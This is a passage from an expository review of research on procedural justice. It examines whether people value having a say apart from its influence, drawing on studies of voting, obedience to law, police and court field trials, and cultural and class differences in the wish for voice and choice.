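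Overestimating their influence is a less convincing explanation for the non-voters who refused to sell their right to vote, because people who thought their vote was so powerful would have had a good reason to use it. Their refusal, together with the fact that people wanted more money to give up the right than to abstain, is the best evidence from voting that people value having a say apart from its influence, though a dislike of selling rights could explain some of it. Turnout alone is much weaker evidence, because concern for others, duty and social pressure can all lead people to vote even if they don't value having a say for its own sake.

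The value that Tontrup and Morton found also differs from the control premium. A principal who keeps a decision gets to make it, but one voter among millions has almost no decision control to give up, so she must value having a voice or being entitled to one. This fits Lind and Tyler's view that people look to procedures for signs of their standing. Tontrup and Morton argue that low turnout doesn't justify quorum rules or limits on referendums, because many of the people who stay at home would still object to losing the right to vote.

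## Whether legitimacy or fear of punishment explains obedience to law

Hardly any voter decides which laws pass, yet most people obey most laws even when no police officer is near. They may be afraid of getting caught. In his 1990 book *Why People Obey the Law*, Tyler argued that people mostly do what they think is right, and that police and courts can strengthen this motive by treating them fairly. If he is right, the wish for a fair hearing affects people's behavior as well as their questionnaire answers.

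### The Chicago survey

Tyler surveyed 1,575 randomly chosen Chicago residents by telephone in the spring of 1984, and 804 of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering, drunk driving and shoplifting, and how likely they thought they were to be caught. He measured legitimacy, the belief that an authority is entitled to obedience, by asking whether people should obey laws they disagree with and how much they respected and supported the police and courts. He also asked how wrong they thought each offence was.

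In *Obeying the Law in America*, Tyler reports that compliance was most strongly associated with personal morality, followed by legitimacy. Both associations were stronger than the one between compliance and the expected risk of punishment, and both remained after he adjusted for that risk.

*Understanding Legal Compliance* (Hamilton 1991), a review of Tyler's book, explains that Tyler concentrated on legitimacy because authorities can change it more easily than people's morals, which the police can do little about. (This Hamilton is a sociologist, not the economist who studied the earnings of the self-employed.) In Tyler's causal chain, fair treatment makes people see the authorities as more legitimate, which makes them obey the law more. People judge fairness mostly by things other than the outcome, such as voice.

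Suppose an officer stops Mara, the nurse, for speeding on her way to the hospital. He can hear her explanation and then give her a ticket, or cut her off and give her the same ticket. Tyler would expect her to respect the police more in the first case, and therefore to speed less in future. If only fear of punishment matters, the two stops should have the same effect on her driving.

Testing this depended on the second round of interviews, which let Tyler compare people's views before and after they dealt with the police or courts. But only 291 of those interviewed again had personal contact in which they had something at stake. Hamilton called the data unusually rich, but warned that other causal models might fit them equally well and that the results from the repeat interviews most needed replication. She also doubted that fair procedures could keep citizens loyal through any hardship.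 She noted that revolutionary leaders usually complain about who gets what, and that people who are short of food may not be content with the freedom to complain about it.

Another problem is that Tyler relied on people to report their own offences. Someone who respects the police may be more reluctant to tell an interviewer that she drives too fast, which would make respect look more closely related to obedience than it is.

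### The case for deterrence

Suppose speeding saves Mara time worth €3, and she has a 1% chance of a €100 fine. The fine costs her €1 on average, so if she cares only about money, she speeds. Raising the chance to 5% or the fine to €500 would stop her, because either change would raise the average cost to €5.

The chance of being caught seems to deter crime more than the severity of the punishment does, as the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review. One plausible reason is that people who don't expect to get caught have little reason to think about the sentence.

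Some of the best evidence comes from Oregon, where budget cuts in 2003 shrank the state police by 36%. Tickets fell by a similar proportion, and DeAngelo and Hansen estimated in 2014 that highway deaths rose by 12% to 14% as a result. The cuts followed a referendum on the state budget, so they weren't a response to how people were driving. Drivers also had no obvious reason to suddenly think the police less legitimate.

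This is more compatible with the Chicago findings than it may seem, because Tyler compared people who lived in the same city under much the same enforcement. Their guesses about the risk of punishment could be poor predictors of who obeys, even if many of them would start speeding once the patrols disappeared. Legitimacy may explain why some people obey more than their neighbours, while policing explains changes in everyone's obedience from year to year.

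The two motives may also reinforce each other. *The effect perceived deterrence on compliance with authorities* (2012) reports a field survey on the severity of sanctions and an experiment on the chance of detection. In both, deterrence and fair procedures each had a stronger effect on compliance when the other was stronger. Perhaps people treat a fine from a fair authority as a judgment on what they did, and one from an unfair authority as bad luck. If so, the share of obedience that each motive explains is not fixed. Tyler, Goff and MacCoun (2015), in *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing in the United States*, add that decades of relying mainly on sanctions did not solve the problem of public trust in the police and courts.

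### What 200,000 answers can show

Researchers have since repeated Tyler's questions in many countries. In 2023 Chan and colleagues pooled 123 studies of policing, with 200,966 participants, and found an average correlation of 0.41 between people's ratings of how fair the police are and how legitimate they are, so the two ratings share about a sixth of their variation. The correlation barely changed when they left out the most influential results.

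Contrary to the relational model, Chan and colleagues found no sign that fair treatment matters more to people who identify with the group the police represent, although only 11 samples had the necessary data. The pooled correlation is between fairness and legitimacy, so it doesn't show whether legitimacy leads to obedience.

With so many participants, chance can't explain the correlation, but a larger sample doesn't show what causes it. In *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, Nagin and Telep (2020) accept that people who report fairer treatment see the police as more legitimate, and that people who see the police as legitimate report obeying the law more. But they argue, as they first did in 2017, that no one has shown that changing how the police behave would change either people's belief in police legitimacy or their obedience to the law.

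Their main reason is that both ratings come from the same person, who has learned over a lifetime from family, neighbours and history what to think of the police. Someone who grew up where officers often harassed residents may call the police both unfair and illegitimate, even if no officer has ever stopped him. Someone with a good job and a mortgage may rate the police highly on both because the system has served her well.

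Causation could also run the other way. People who already trust the police may interpret an ambiguous encounter charitably, or fill gaps in their memory of it with what they believe about officers in general. Tyler himself found in his early research that people's previous views of the authorities influenced how fair they thought their later treatment was.

Terpstra (2021) compared people's ratings of police fairness with what officers did in 218 encounters in the Netherlands, and found no evidence that people perceived more fairness when the police behaved more fairly. A sample of that size could miss the effect of small differences in behaviour. But if perceptions depend so little on behaviour, a police force could treat people better without increasing perceived fairness, and so without the gains in legitimacy and obedience that Tyler expects to follow from it.

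Nagin and Telep also doubt that fair treatment can do much to reduce violence and theft, because nearly everyone already accepts the laws against them. Respect for the police is unlikely to be what keeps a man from robbing his neighbour. Legitimacy could matter more for offences that many people don't think are wrong. Tyler's examples include illegal parking and copying software. The Chicago survey asked mostly about minor offences, so it may be weak evidence about serious crime.

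### Following the same people over time

Repeated interviews can separate changes in a person's views from lasting differences between people. Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith (2020), in *Reassessing the Relationship between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy*, used a study of 1,354 young people from Philadelphia and Maricopa County, Arizona, who had been charged with serious offences committed between the ages of 14 and 17. Interviewers questioned them seven times, at six-month intervals, over the first three years.

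Earlier researchers had used long questionnaires from this study that mixed different things. The legitimacy scale, for example, included five questions about courts. Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith kept four questions about respect and support for the police. They measured fairness with four questions about whether the police treat people equally and one question about voice, which asked respondents to think of people they knew and say how much of their story the police had let them tell.

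In the initial simple correlations, young people who thought the police fairer in one interview also tended to think them more legitimate in the next, as Tyler would predict. But perceived legitimacy predicted later perceived fairness about as well, and often better.

They then divided each answer into the person's usual level and the departure from it. Leaving aside changes in the average for the whole group, person $i$'s ratings of legitimacy and fairness in interview $t$ are

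$$L_{it} = \bar L_i + l_{it}, \qquad F_{it} = \bar F_i + f_{it}$$

where $\bar L_i$ and $\bar F_i$ are the usual levels, and $l_{it}$ and $f_{it}$ are the departures. Suppose Ben usually gives the police 4 out of 5 on both scales and Sam usually gives them 2. Comparing Ben with Sam produces a strong correlation even if neither ever changes his mind. Anything about them that stays the same, such as race or upbringing, affects only their usual levels, so an analysis of the departures removes it.

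The remaining question is whether an unusually good rating for fairness predicts an unusually good one for legitimacy six months later:

$$l_{it} = a\,f_{i,t-1} + b\,l_{i,t-1} + e_{it}$$

Here $b$ measures how far a departure from a person's usual legitimacy rating carries over to the next interview, and $e_{it}$ is the part the model doesn't explain. If Tyler is right, $a$ should be positive. For instance, when Sam raises his fairness rating from 2 to 3, his legitimacy rating should be above its usual 2 at the next interview. A second equation tests whether legitimacy ratings predict later fairness ratings, and the model allows both ratings to move together within a single interview.

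Two measures of fairness and six intervals between interviews gave twelve estimates of $a$. Only two were significantly positive, and one was significantly negative. Only one of the twelve estimates in the reverse direction was significant. Most of the original correlation came from lasting differences between people and from the tendency of views about legitimacy to persist. Those views also diverged, with people who started out hostile to the police becoming more so.

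Within a single interview, the two ratings still rose and fell together, but only slightly. The association was about a fifth of what other researchers had found with similar questions in the same study without adjusting for lasting differences or earlier views. Controlling for many background characteristics doesn't seem to be an adequate substitute for those adjustments. One earlier analysis controlled for fifteen and still found an association about ten times as large as the one Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith found with the original scales.

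This is strong evidence against treating the survey correlations as causal, but weaker evidence that fair treatment has no effect. Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith point out that an effect could fade within six months, or could have shaped these young people's views before the study began. Their fairness questions also concerned how the police treat others, so the analysis hardly tests what happens when an officer listens to Sam himself. Both of the positive results, out of six, came from the question about voice. Two results are too few to support a conclusion, but they are a reason to test voice separately rather than include it in a general measure of fairness.

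Other evidence on timing is mixed. *The Process-Based Model of Policing Revisited* reports three rounds of interviews with 617 people, mostly from high-crime parts of Baltimore. Again, perceived fairness barely predicted whether people later felt obliged to obey the police, and there was some evidence that feeling obliged predicted later perceptions of fairness. But in a 2019 study by Trinkner and colleagues, people's earlier views of the police didn't determine how fair they thought an officer was in a scene the researchers described to them.

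### Replies from experiments

Tyler answered Nagin and Telep in 2017 by citing experiments in workplaces and simulated courtrooms, where researchers varied the procedure and found that fair treatment changed people's attitudes. He also thought it unrealistic to expect one encounter with an officer to undo views formed over a lifetime. That is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it makes the theory much less useful to a police chief. If single encounters change little, better manners at traffic stops may take many years to affect obedience, and few studies last long enough to test this.

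Pósch (2018), in *Procedural Justice Theory and the Black Box of Causality*, found more direct support for Tyler's theory in several online experiments with British and American participants and in data from a randomized trial of Scottish traffic police. Most of the causal evidence agreed with the theory. Fair treatment increased legitimacy and affected compliance with the law through people's sense of duty to obey.

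To reach the second conclusion, he had to split the effect of fair treatment in two. Let $Y(t,m)$ be a person's willingness to obey after treatment $t$, which is 1 if fair and 0 if unfair, when her belief in legitimacy is $m$. Let $M_1$ and $M_0$ be the beliefs she would have after fair and unfair treatment. Then

$$Y(1,M_1) - Y(0,M_0) = \big[Y(1,M_1) - Y(1,M_0)\big] + \big[Y(1,M_0) - Y(0,M_0)\big]$$

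The left-hand bracket is the part of the effect that works through legitimacy. Nobody can observe $Y(1,M_0)$, because it describes someone who was treated fairly but sees the police as she would have after unfair treatment. Researchers have to estimate it from other people, and the estimate is right only if no unmeasured factor affects both legitimacy and obedience. Random assignment can't ensure this, because it determines who gets fair treatment but not who comes to see the police as legitimate. Nagin and Telep's worry about common causes therefore still applies to the step from legitimacy to obedience.

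Pósch also found that fair treatment increased legitimacy by giving people a sense of personal power, not by making them identify with a group. This counts somewhat against the relational model and fits better with the idea that people value a hearing because it makes them feel less at someone else's mercy.

Many recent experiments ask people to imagine an encounter with an officer. Nivette reviewed those that used written scenes and found fairly consistent effects when the officer was fair in every respect, but mixed results for single elements such as voice. Comparing a completely fair officer with a completely unfair one can show that treatment matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of having a chance to speak.

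*Evaluating the causal mechanisms from procedural justice to police legitimacy and compliance* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,003 American adults read about a traffic stop, with the officer's behaviour varied. Better treatment was associated with greater legitimacy, but not with greater willingness to comply. *Assessing the causal mechanisms underlying procedural justice theory in the Netherlands* (2026) repeats the experiment with a representative Dutch sample. Better treatment was again associated with greater legitimacy, at least for the officer in the scene.

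Both experiments asked participants about details that the scene left open. If people who read about a rude officer also picture a rougher neighbourhood, for example, the two groups are no longer reacting only to the rudeness. In the Dutch experiment the groups did picture such details differently, so the difference in legitimacy can't be attributed to treatment alone. In their own words, participants often said they would trust and obey the officer, whatever he was like, because that is what people generally do. The Dutch experiment therefore reproduces Tyler's association but adds to the doubts about what explains it.

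### Fair treatment without less crime

Thacher argues in *The limits of procedural justice* that reformers have relied on a causal claim that the evidence doesn't establish. He also worries that a focus on courtesy distracts from the question of when the police should use force at all. For example, an officer may listen patiently to a driver during a stop that wasn't justified.

Nagin and Telep still want the police to treat people fairly. They think fair treatment has social value in its own right, whether or not it reduces crime, though they add that researchers still have to demonstrate the benefits. That possible value matters more to the question of whether people value voice than the dispute over crime rates does. Mara may keep to the speed limit after either kind of traffic stop because she has seen what car accidents do to people. She could still be better off for having had the chance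 to explain herself, even though a record of her driving wouldn't show it.

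## Field trials of fair treatment by police and courts

Surveys leave it unclear whether fairer treatment makes people think better of the police, so several research teams have randomly assigned which drivers or streets receive it. These trials rarely test voice alone. Officers learn to listen, show impartiality, treat people with respect and explain their actions, all in the same encounter. If citizens then rate the police more highly, any of these could be the reason, as could an extra minute of friendly attention.

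### Two trials at the roadside

Police in Queensland, Australia, can stop any driver for a breath test. The test takes about half a minute, and the officer says little except how to blow into the device. In *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police* (2012), Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues randomly assigned 60 roadblocks to this routine or to a longer script. Officers using the script told drivers that the stop was random, explained why they worried about drink-driving, asked for ideas about preventing crime, and thanked drivers for something they had done right, such as wearing a seatbelt. These drivers also got a police newsletter.

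This trial comes close to testing voice that can't change a decision, because the breath test determines whether a driver may go, whatever she says about crime prevention. Drivers who heard the script thought the police had treated them more fairly. They were also more satisfied, by 0.18 standard deviations, which is a small effect. If we picked one driver at random from each group, the one who had heard the script would be more satisfied about 55% of the time.

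More of them also said that the stop had changed their view of the police (17.4% against 12.5%). But CrimeSolutions' *Queensland Community Engagement Trial (QCET)*, an American government profile of the trial, points out that drivers weren't asked whether their view had improved or worsened, so those who came to think less of the police would also have answered yes.

Only 13.2% of drivers returned the questionnaire. *Nonresponse Bias in Randomized Controlled Experiments in Criminology* (2013) tested how much the other drivers would have to differ from these respondents to overturn the results, and concluded that the results were robust even under extreme assumptions. But nobody knows what the drivers who didn't respond thought, and if the script had no effect on them, the average gain in satisfaction among all drivers would be only about 0.02 standard deviations.

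The gain may also have little to do with having a say. In *A field experiment on community policing and police legitimacy*, officers made short, friendly home visits that didn't involve enforcement, and these visits substantially improved residents' attitudes toward the police.

MacQueen and Bradford (2015), in *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, tried to repeat the Queensland trial in Scotland during a Christmas road safety campaign. Scottish police can't breath-test drivers at random, so their stops were longer and more varied, and included checks on lights and tyres. The officers didn't want to follow a script, so those in the experimental group got a card of key messages to work into the conversation and a leaflet to hand out.

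| | Queensland | Scotland |
|---|---|---|
| **Unit of random assignment** | 60 roadblocks | 20 police units, in 10 matched pairs |
| **Usual stop** | Very short, with little conversation | Longer, with a good deal of conversation |
| **Questionnaires returned** | 2,762 of 21,000 (13.2%) | 816 of 12,431 (6.6%) |
| **Effect on perceived fairness** | Positive | Negative, significant only at the 10% level |
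| **Effect on satisfaction** | Positive | Negative, significant only at the 10% level |

Drivers' ratings of fairness rose by 0.14 points in the Scottish control areas between the first week of the campaign and the later weeks, but fell by 0.04 in the experimental areas. Satisfaction followed the same pattern. According to the paper's abstract, trust in the officers also fell, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The card and leaflet had no significant effect on general trust in the police or on legitimacy.

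So the experimental areas hardly got worse, and most of the gap comes from an improvement in the control areas. Two control units supplied 39% of all the replies, so a few unusually good weeks there could have produced much of that improvement. Scottish drivers' ratings of respect also had little room to rise, since 87% called the officers completely respectful. Ratings of voice had more room, since 73% agreed that the officer had given them a chance to express their views.

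### Why the Scottish trial went wrong

MacQueen and Bradford first suspected that the extra messages had kept drivers waiting too long or made officers sound stilted. They then interviewed 55 officers from the experimental units for a second paper, *Where did it all go wrong?* (2016). Nine of the ten units had thought the card was a compulsory script, and officers in the tenth didn't remember seeing it. Some officers refused to use it. Others tried it once or for a week, then went back to their usual way of talking.

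The leaflet reached most drivers. Only 20 of the 174 who answered a question about it couldn't recall it, and those 20 were less happy with the stop than the rest. This suggests that the leaflet wasn't what annoyed people.

If the officers had ignored the card, ratings in their areas should have risen as they did elsewhere. MacQueen and Bradford therefore think resentment may have affected how officers treated drivers. Scotland had merged its eight police forces into one eight months earlier, and officers complained that managers now counted tickets and gave no credit for warnings. Many took the card as criticism from their superiors, and some found it insulting. A few accepted that drivers might have noticed their mood.

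This is plausible, but the merger affected the control units too, so it could explain the result only if it made officers react badly to the card. MacQueen and Bradford didn't interview officers in the control units for comparison. Most of the interviews also took place at least a year after the trial, and the officers heard the results, which may have affected their memories.

Some officers had helped design the messages, but many others just received an order with no explanation. Their complaint was much like that of Jonas, the nurse who was put on the roster without being asked. The trial may be better evidence of police officers' wish for a say than of drivers'.

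The data still gave Tyler's theory some support later. *Prying open the black box of causality* (Pósch, 2020) found that the negative effect was fairly consistent across the trial, which makes it less likely that one or two unusual units produced it. This consistency is a little surprising given how differently the units used the card, unless the cause was something they had in common, such as the leaflet or the resentment.

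Pósch then estimated how much of the effect on legitimacy passed through drivers' sense of fairness. By this route, the intervention lowered drivers' feeling that the police share their values by 0.21 points and their sense of a duty to obey by 0.15, as Tyler would predict. But as in his earlier work, something unmeasured could have affected ratings of both fairness and legitimacy. For example, a driver annoyed about a ticket may have rated the police lower on both. Pósch found the estimates only moderately robust to such hidden causes.

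### Whether training changes what officers do

A card can fail because officers don't believe in it, so other trials have spent days on training. In *Shaping Police Officer Mindsets and Behaviors*, Canales, Santini and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 1,854 officers in Mexico City and invited about half of them to a three-day course. They wrote the material with police officers and used the first third of the course to let officers talk about their frustrations with the public. This was almost the opposite of what happened in Scotland, though the trial didn't test whether this approach explained its results.

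About 80 days later, trained officers agreed more strongly with the principles of fair treatment, by 0.38 standard deviations. To see whether they also behaved differently, Canales and colleagues sent actors into the streets with hidden cameras. In one scene, an actor asked an officer to deal with someone who was supposedly photographing cars and houses. In the other, the actor accused a transgender woman of indecent exposure. Observers scored the recordings. Trained officers scored 0.21 standard deviations better and were less likely to mock, interrupt or intimidate people.

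Officers who patrolled higher-crime areas showed no detectable improvement in behaviour, even though their attitudes had changed as much as other officers'. Police and residents have the most reason to distrust each other in those areas. The trial also didn't measure the opinions of any real citizens, so it shows that training can make officers fairer, but not that anyone is better off as a result.

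Complaints from the public are a more direct sign of how people feel about their treatment. The Chicago police department trained its officers in groups over several years. *Optimizing precision in stepped-wedge designs via machine learning and quadratic inference functions* (2026) says that 5,537 officers were randomly assigned to 72 monthly starting dates. Researchers can then compare trained officers with those still waiting, which removes the effect of citywide changes.

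Wood, Tyler and Papachristos reported in 2020 that procedural justice training had reduced complaints against police by 10% and the use of force by 6%. Wood, Tyler and colleagues later withdrew those estimates, explaining in *Revised findings for "Procedural justice training reduces police use of force and complaints against officers"* that a subtle statistical problem had made the effects look too large. *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (2021) reports that the corrected analysis found no significant effect on complaints and a borderline significant effect on force.

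The training may still have done some good. Trained officers often worked alongside untrained ones, and if they influenced each other, the comparison would understate the effect. But the Chicago study no longer provides strong evidence that citizens notice the difference.

### Twenty-eight officers in three cities

In *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (2022), Weisburd, Telep and colleagues measured officers' behaviour, residents' opinions and crime in the same trial. They chose 40 high-crime residential streets in each of three American cities, Tucson, Cambridge and Houston, and randomly divided the streets into two groups. They paired 28 patrol officers by background and randomly picked one from each pair for a five-day course on fair treatment. The other 14 got half a day of training in police tactics.

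For nine months, each group of officers patrolled its own group of streets. The trained officers were supposed to build trust as well as reduce crime, while the others only had to reduce crime. The trial therefore tests the combined effect of the course and the added goal.

Observers who didn't know which officers had taken the course rode along on 129 shifts. They found that trained officers gave people more of a chance to speak (by 0.39 standard deviations), were more neutral and respectful, and were rude much less often. Trained officers also made over 60% fewer arrests.

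Residents noticed some of this. Compared with people on the other streets, they became less likely to say that the police harassed people or used too much force. Over half of the difference in perceived harassment came from opinions getting worse on the other streets. The result for force is weaker than it looks because Weisburd and colleagues tested only for an improvement. A test for a change in either direction would give a p-value of about 0.06.

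But residents' ratings of police fairness and legitimacy hardly differed between the two groups of streets. Weisburd and colleagues suggest that other officers may have diluted the effect, since the trained officers supplied only about half to 60% of the police time on their streets. The survey also went to households rather than to people the officers had dealt with. Residents usually have to talk to an officer to find out whether he listens, even if they can see from a distance whether the police are rough with people.

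Recorded crime fell by 14% relative to the other streets. An incident enters these records only when an officer writes a report, so officers who made fewer arrests may also have recorded fewer crimes. Weisburd and colleagues reply that the effect was larger than average in Cambridge, where neither group made many arrests. Calls from residents, which don't depend on officers' reports, were 9% lower, but both this difference and the 10% difference in recorded crime in the six months after the trial could be due to chance.

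The small number of officers matters less for the results on behaviour, because observers saw the same officers repeatedly and the analysis allowed for differences between them. The results for streets are less secure. If one of the four untrained officers in Houston happened to be a bully, people on several streets would report more harassment, and the survey would count each street as separate evidence. Suppose each officer had his own streets, about four each. The number of independent streets that the data are really worth is then roughly

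$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{120}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of streets per officer, here 120 ÷ 28 or about 4.3, and $\rho$ is the share of the differences between streets that comes from who patrols them. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the 120 streets are worth about 90, and the fall in recorded crime is still significant, with a p-value of about 0.04 instead of the published 0.015. If $\rho$ is 0.5, they are worth about 45, and the p-value rises to about 0.13. The published analysis of crime doesn't adjust for this, so the 14% is a promising result that needs a repeat with many more officers.

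### What reviewers have concluded

Mazerolle and colleagues reviewed the earlier evidence in 2013 for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social programmes. They concluded that police efforts to increase their legitimacy consistently improved citizens' views of the police and slightly reduced reoffending. They thought dialogue between officers and citizens was an important part of this, but most of the programmes also changed several other things.

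A committee of the American National Academies, chaired by Weisburd, was more cautious in 2018. It found too few rigorous studies to say whether fair treatment by the police affects attitudes or crime, much as Nagin and Telep had argued. Weisburd and colleagues think their trial is a reason to revise that conclusion, but they say the trial doesn't support the step from fair treatment to legitimacy in Tyler's theory.

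A policy assessment by the Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank, cites two randomized trials of police scripts. The scripts improved people's opinions of the encounter in both trials, but improved their opinions of the police in general in only one. Drivers may judge the officer in front of them without changing their minds about the whole force after one short conversation.

### Courts

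There is little evidence from courts. No large experiment seems to have randomly varied whether judges listened to the people appearing before them.

One of the most cited studies of fair treatment and reoffending used data from an experiment in the late 1980s, in which Milwaukee police randomly arrested or only warned suspects in 1,200 cases of domestic violence. Paternoster and colleagues reported in 1997 that arrested men who felt the police had treated them fairly were less likely to be violent again than arrested men who didn't, and about as likely as men who were only warned. If fair treatment caused this, it offset the effect of the much harsher outcome, arrest. But the experiment randomized only arrest, not how fairly the police treated suspects. A suspect who stays calm may get more patience from the police and also be less likely to hit his partner again.

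In the 1990s, researchers in Canberra, Australia, randomly sent offenders who had admitted guilt either to court or to a restorative conference. At a conference, the offender talks with the people affected about the harm and helps to agree on how to put it right. Offenders generally found this fairer than court. Reoffending fell substantially among young violent offenders but not among drink-drivers, which suggests that being heard isn't enough on its own to make people obey the law. Conferences also gave offenders far more time, a share in the decision and often a meeting with their victim, so we can't tell how much voice contributed.

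More recent trials of court communication have mostly tested whether clearer information changes behavior. In New York, for example, Fishbane, Ouss and Shah found in 2020 that text message reminders cut missed court dates by about a fifth. People may have forgotten the date, so the result is little evidence about the effects of fair treatment.

A better trial would be hard to run, because courts can't deny half of defendants a hearing they have a right to. Researchers could instead train randomly chosen judges to ask more questions and explain their decisions, but they would need many judges to avoid the problem of the trial with 28 police officers.

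## How much the wish for voice differs between people and cultures

Most research on voice comes from rich Western countries, where people vote, sit on committees and learn at school to give their opinions. They may want a say because people everywhere do, or because they grew up expecting one. Some findings from other countries support the first explanation. The Indonesian villagers in Olken's study welcomed a vote on local projects, although village heads had controlled almost all spending until 1998. Japanese participants in the delegation game gave up about as much as French ones to avoid leaving a decision to a computer program. But the Indonesian trial had no Western comparison group, and the delegation game concerns decision control rather than voice.

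### Managers who don't ask

In *Culture and Procedural Justice*, Brockner, Ackerman and colleagues (2001) suggest that people mind having no voice mainly when they think they are entitled to one. They expected this reaction to depend on power distance, the extent to which people accept unequal power as natural or even desirable. For example, someone high in power distance might agree that asking a manager for a raise is disrespectful, even when the raise is deserved.

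In their first study, 136 business students at Columbia University and 118 students on trade courses in China imagined working for a company in upheaval. Some read that a new manager repeatedly asked for employees' views before deciding on changes. Others read that the manager decided on changes and then announced them. The students rated how committed they would feel to the company and how much the manager tried to involve them in decisions. The second study gave much the same story to 183 American and 114 Mexican business students and used a longer scale.

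| | Commitment without voice | Commitment with voice | Difference in commitment | Difference in perceived involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States, first study (1–5)** | 2.63 | 3.57 | 0.94 | 2.46 |
| **China (1–5)** | 3.27 | 3.60 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| **United States, second study (1–7)** | 3.05 | 4.56 | 1.51 | 4.73 |
| **Mexico (1–7)** | 3.80 | 4.81 | 1.01 | 2.63 |

Voice increased students' commitment in all three countries, but the increase was only about a third as large in China, and two thirds as large in Mexico, as in the United States. Students in the three countries felt about equally committed when the manager asked for their views. The effect was larger in the United States because American students were more resentful of a manager who didn't ask.

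The last column complicates this result, because the Chinese students saw much less difference between the two managers than the Americans did. Dividing the change in commitment by the change in perceived involvement gives 0.50 for China and 0.38 for the United States in the first study, and 0.38 for Mexico and 0.32 for the United States in the second. By this measure, the Chinese and Mexican students cared at least as much about being involved as the Americans did, but were less inclined to see a manager who simply announces decisions as shutting them out. The Chinese students read the story in English, which may also have made the two managers seem more alike to them, but the Mexican students read it in Spanish.

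Brockner and colleagues also checked this by relating each student's commitment to their own rating of the manager. That relation was stronger in the United States than in China, but not detectably stronger than in Mexico. So we can't be sure how much of the difference between countries comes from what people want and how much from what they notice.

The evidence that power distance explains the difference is also mixed. In the first study, answers to the four questions about power distance weren't very consistent with each other within each country. The difference between countries disappeared when the analysis let the effect of voice vary with power distance, but power distance didn't have a significant effect either, so the study couldn't separate its effect from that of country. In the second study, which used better questions, attitudes to hierarchy still mattered but nationality no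 longer did. In a later study within a single culture, voice made more difference to the attitudes and job performance of employees who were less accepting of hierarchy, which also fits this explanation.

Lind, Tyler and Huo found in 1997 that people who felt they had more voice in a dispute thought it was handled more fairly, and that this link was equally strong in cultures with high and low power distance. The two findings are compatible, because people in many places may agree that a hearing is fairer but differ in how much they hold it against a boss who doesn't give them one.

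People who accept hierarchy may also judge fairness by something other than voice. *Voice or Consistency* compares voice with Leventhal's rule that an authority should treat everyone alike, because people who accept hierarchy are thought to like strict structures. A nurse like this might not mind that nobody asked her about the roster, but might object if the manager bent the rules for a friend.

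### When a mother chooses

The best-known challenge to the idea that everyone prefers to choose is Iyengar and Lepper's *Rethinking the Value of Choice* (1999). They gave word puzzles to Asian American and Anglo American children aged seven to nine. *Indecision Making* reports that a third of the children picked one of six categories of puzzle and one of six coloured pens. The experimenter told another third which to use, and told the rest that their mothers had picked for them. These two groups actually got whatever the last child with a free choice had picked, so their puzzles were no worse.

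In one study, Anglo American children solved the most puzzles and played longest when they had chosen for themselves, while Asian American children were most motivated when they thought their mothers had chosen. A second study found a similar difference with choices made by peers.

These children were motivated when someone they trusted chose for them, not when just anyone did. They may have believed that their mothers knew which puzzle they would enjoy, which would be an instrumental reason, or wanted to please their mothers. In *What Drives Whom*, Hernandez and Iyengar suggest a third explanation: people in cultures that stress interdependence see the group as acting through its members, so a choice by the group is partly their own.

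There doesn't seem to be a large direct replication, but Bao and Lam studied the same question among Chinese schoolchildren in 2008. Choosing for themselves made little difference to the children's motivation when they felt close to the mother or teacher who would otherwise choose. When they didn't feel close to her, they were more motivated if they chose for themselves. This supports the idea that trust matters, but not the stronger result that children work hardest when their mothers choose.

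Research in India also suggests that choosing has a different meaning there. In the six studies of *Let your preference be your guide*, Savani, Markus and Conner (2008) found that middle-class Indians' choices followed their personal preferences less closely than North Americans' did. In a study by Tripathi (2018), Indians were far more likely than Americans to prefer a message that appealed to workers' obligations over one that appealed to personal choice. But workers who prefer such a message may still want a say in what their obligations are.

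If cultural independence explains the wish to choose, people in more individualistic countries should pay more to choose between equally good options. *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy* did not find this in the nine countries it studied. Instead, the preference for choice was correlated with power distance, as the preference for voice was in Brockner and colleagues' research. It also predicted how far a country's companies leave decisions to their managers. Nine countries are too few to settle the matter, but because the options were equally good, better outcomes can't explain the differences.

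Results are more uniform when people answer questions without having to give anything up. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira and colleagues found much the same tendency to value freedom for its own sake in all ten countries they studied. People may agree that freedom is valuable in principle but differ in how much they would give up to make one more choice themselves.

### Autonomy without independence

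Deci and Ryan's supporters answer findings like Iyengar and Lepper's by saying that people are autonomous when they endorse what they are doing, no matter who suggested it. On this view, a child who gladly does the puzzle her mother picked could be satisfying her need for autonomy.

In 2003 Chirkov and colleagues asked 559 students in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States why they would follow various customs, some of which stressed the individual and others the group. In all four countries, students who followed customs because they believed in them reported greater well-being than those who felt pressured. In 2015 Chen and colleagues found that students in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States were better off when they felt more autonomous, including those who expressed less desire for autonomy.

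The second result fits Deci and Ryan's claim that people can need autonomy without asking for it. However, both studies rely on self-ratings, and a cheerful mood can raise all of a person's ratings. The theory is also hard to test against Iyengar and Lepper's results, because if willing obedience counts as autonomy, the fact that some children work hardest for their mothers is not evidence against a universal need for autonomy.

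Even if everyone needs autonomy in this sense, not everyone may need voice. Mara may be more likely to agree with the roster if her manager asks her first, but how much more likely could well depend on where she grew up.

### Social class

Differences within a country can be as large as those between countries. In 2005 Alana Snibbe and Hazel Markus reported several studies comparing American college graduates with Americans who had only a high school education. In one, participants chose a pen, and the experimenter then took it back from some of them and gave them a different one. Graduates who got a replacement liked their pen less than graduates who kept their choice. Participants with less education rated their pens about equally either way.

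In *When Choice Does Not Equal Freedom*, Stephens, Fryberg and Markus (2010) trace such differences to daily life. Middle-class Americans have more money, move house more easily and have more opportunities to choose, and their parents encourage them from an early age to say what they like. On this account, a graduate sees choosing as a way to express herself, so losing her choice feels like an insult.

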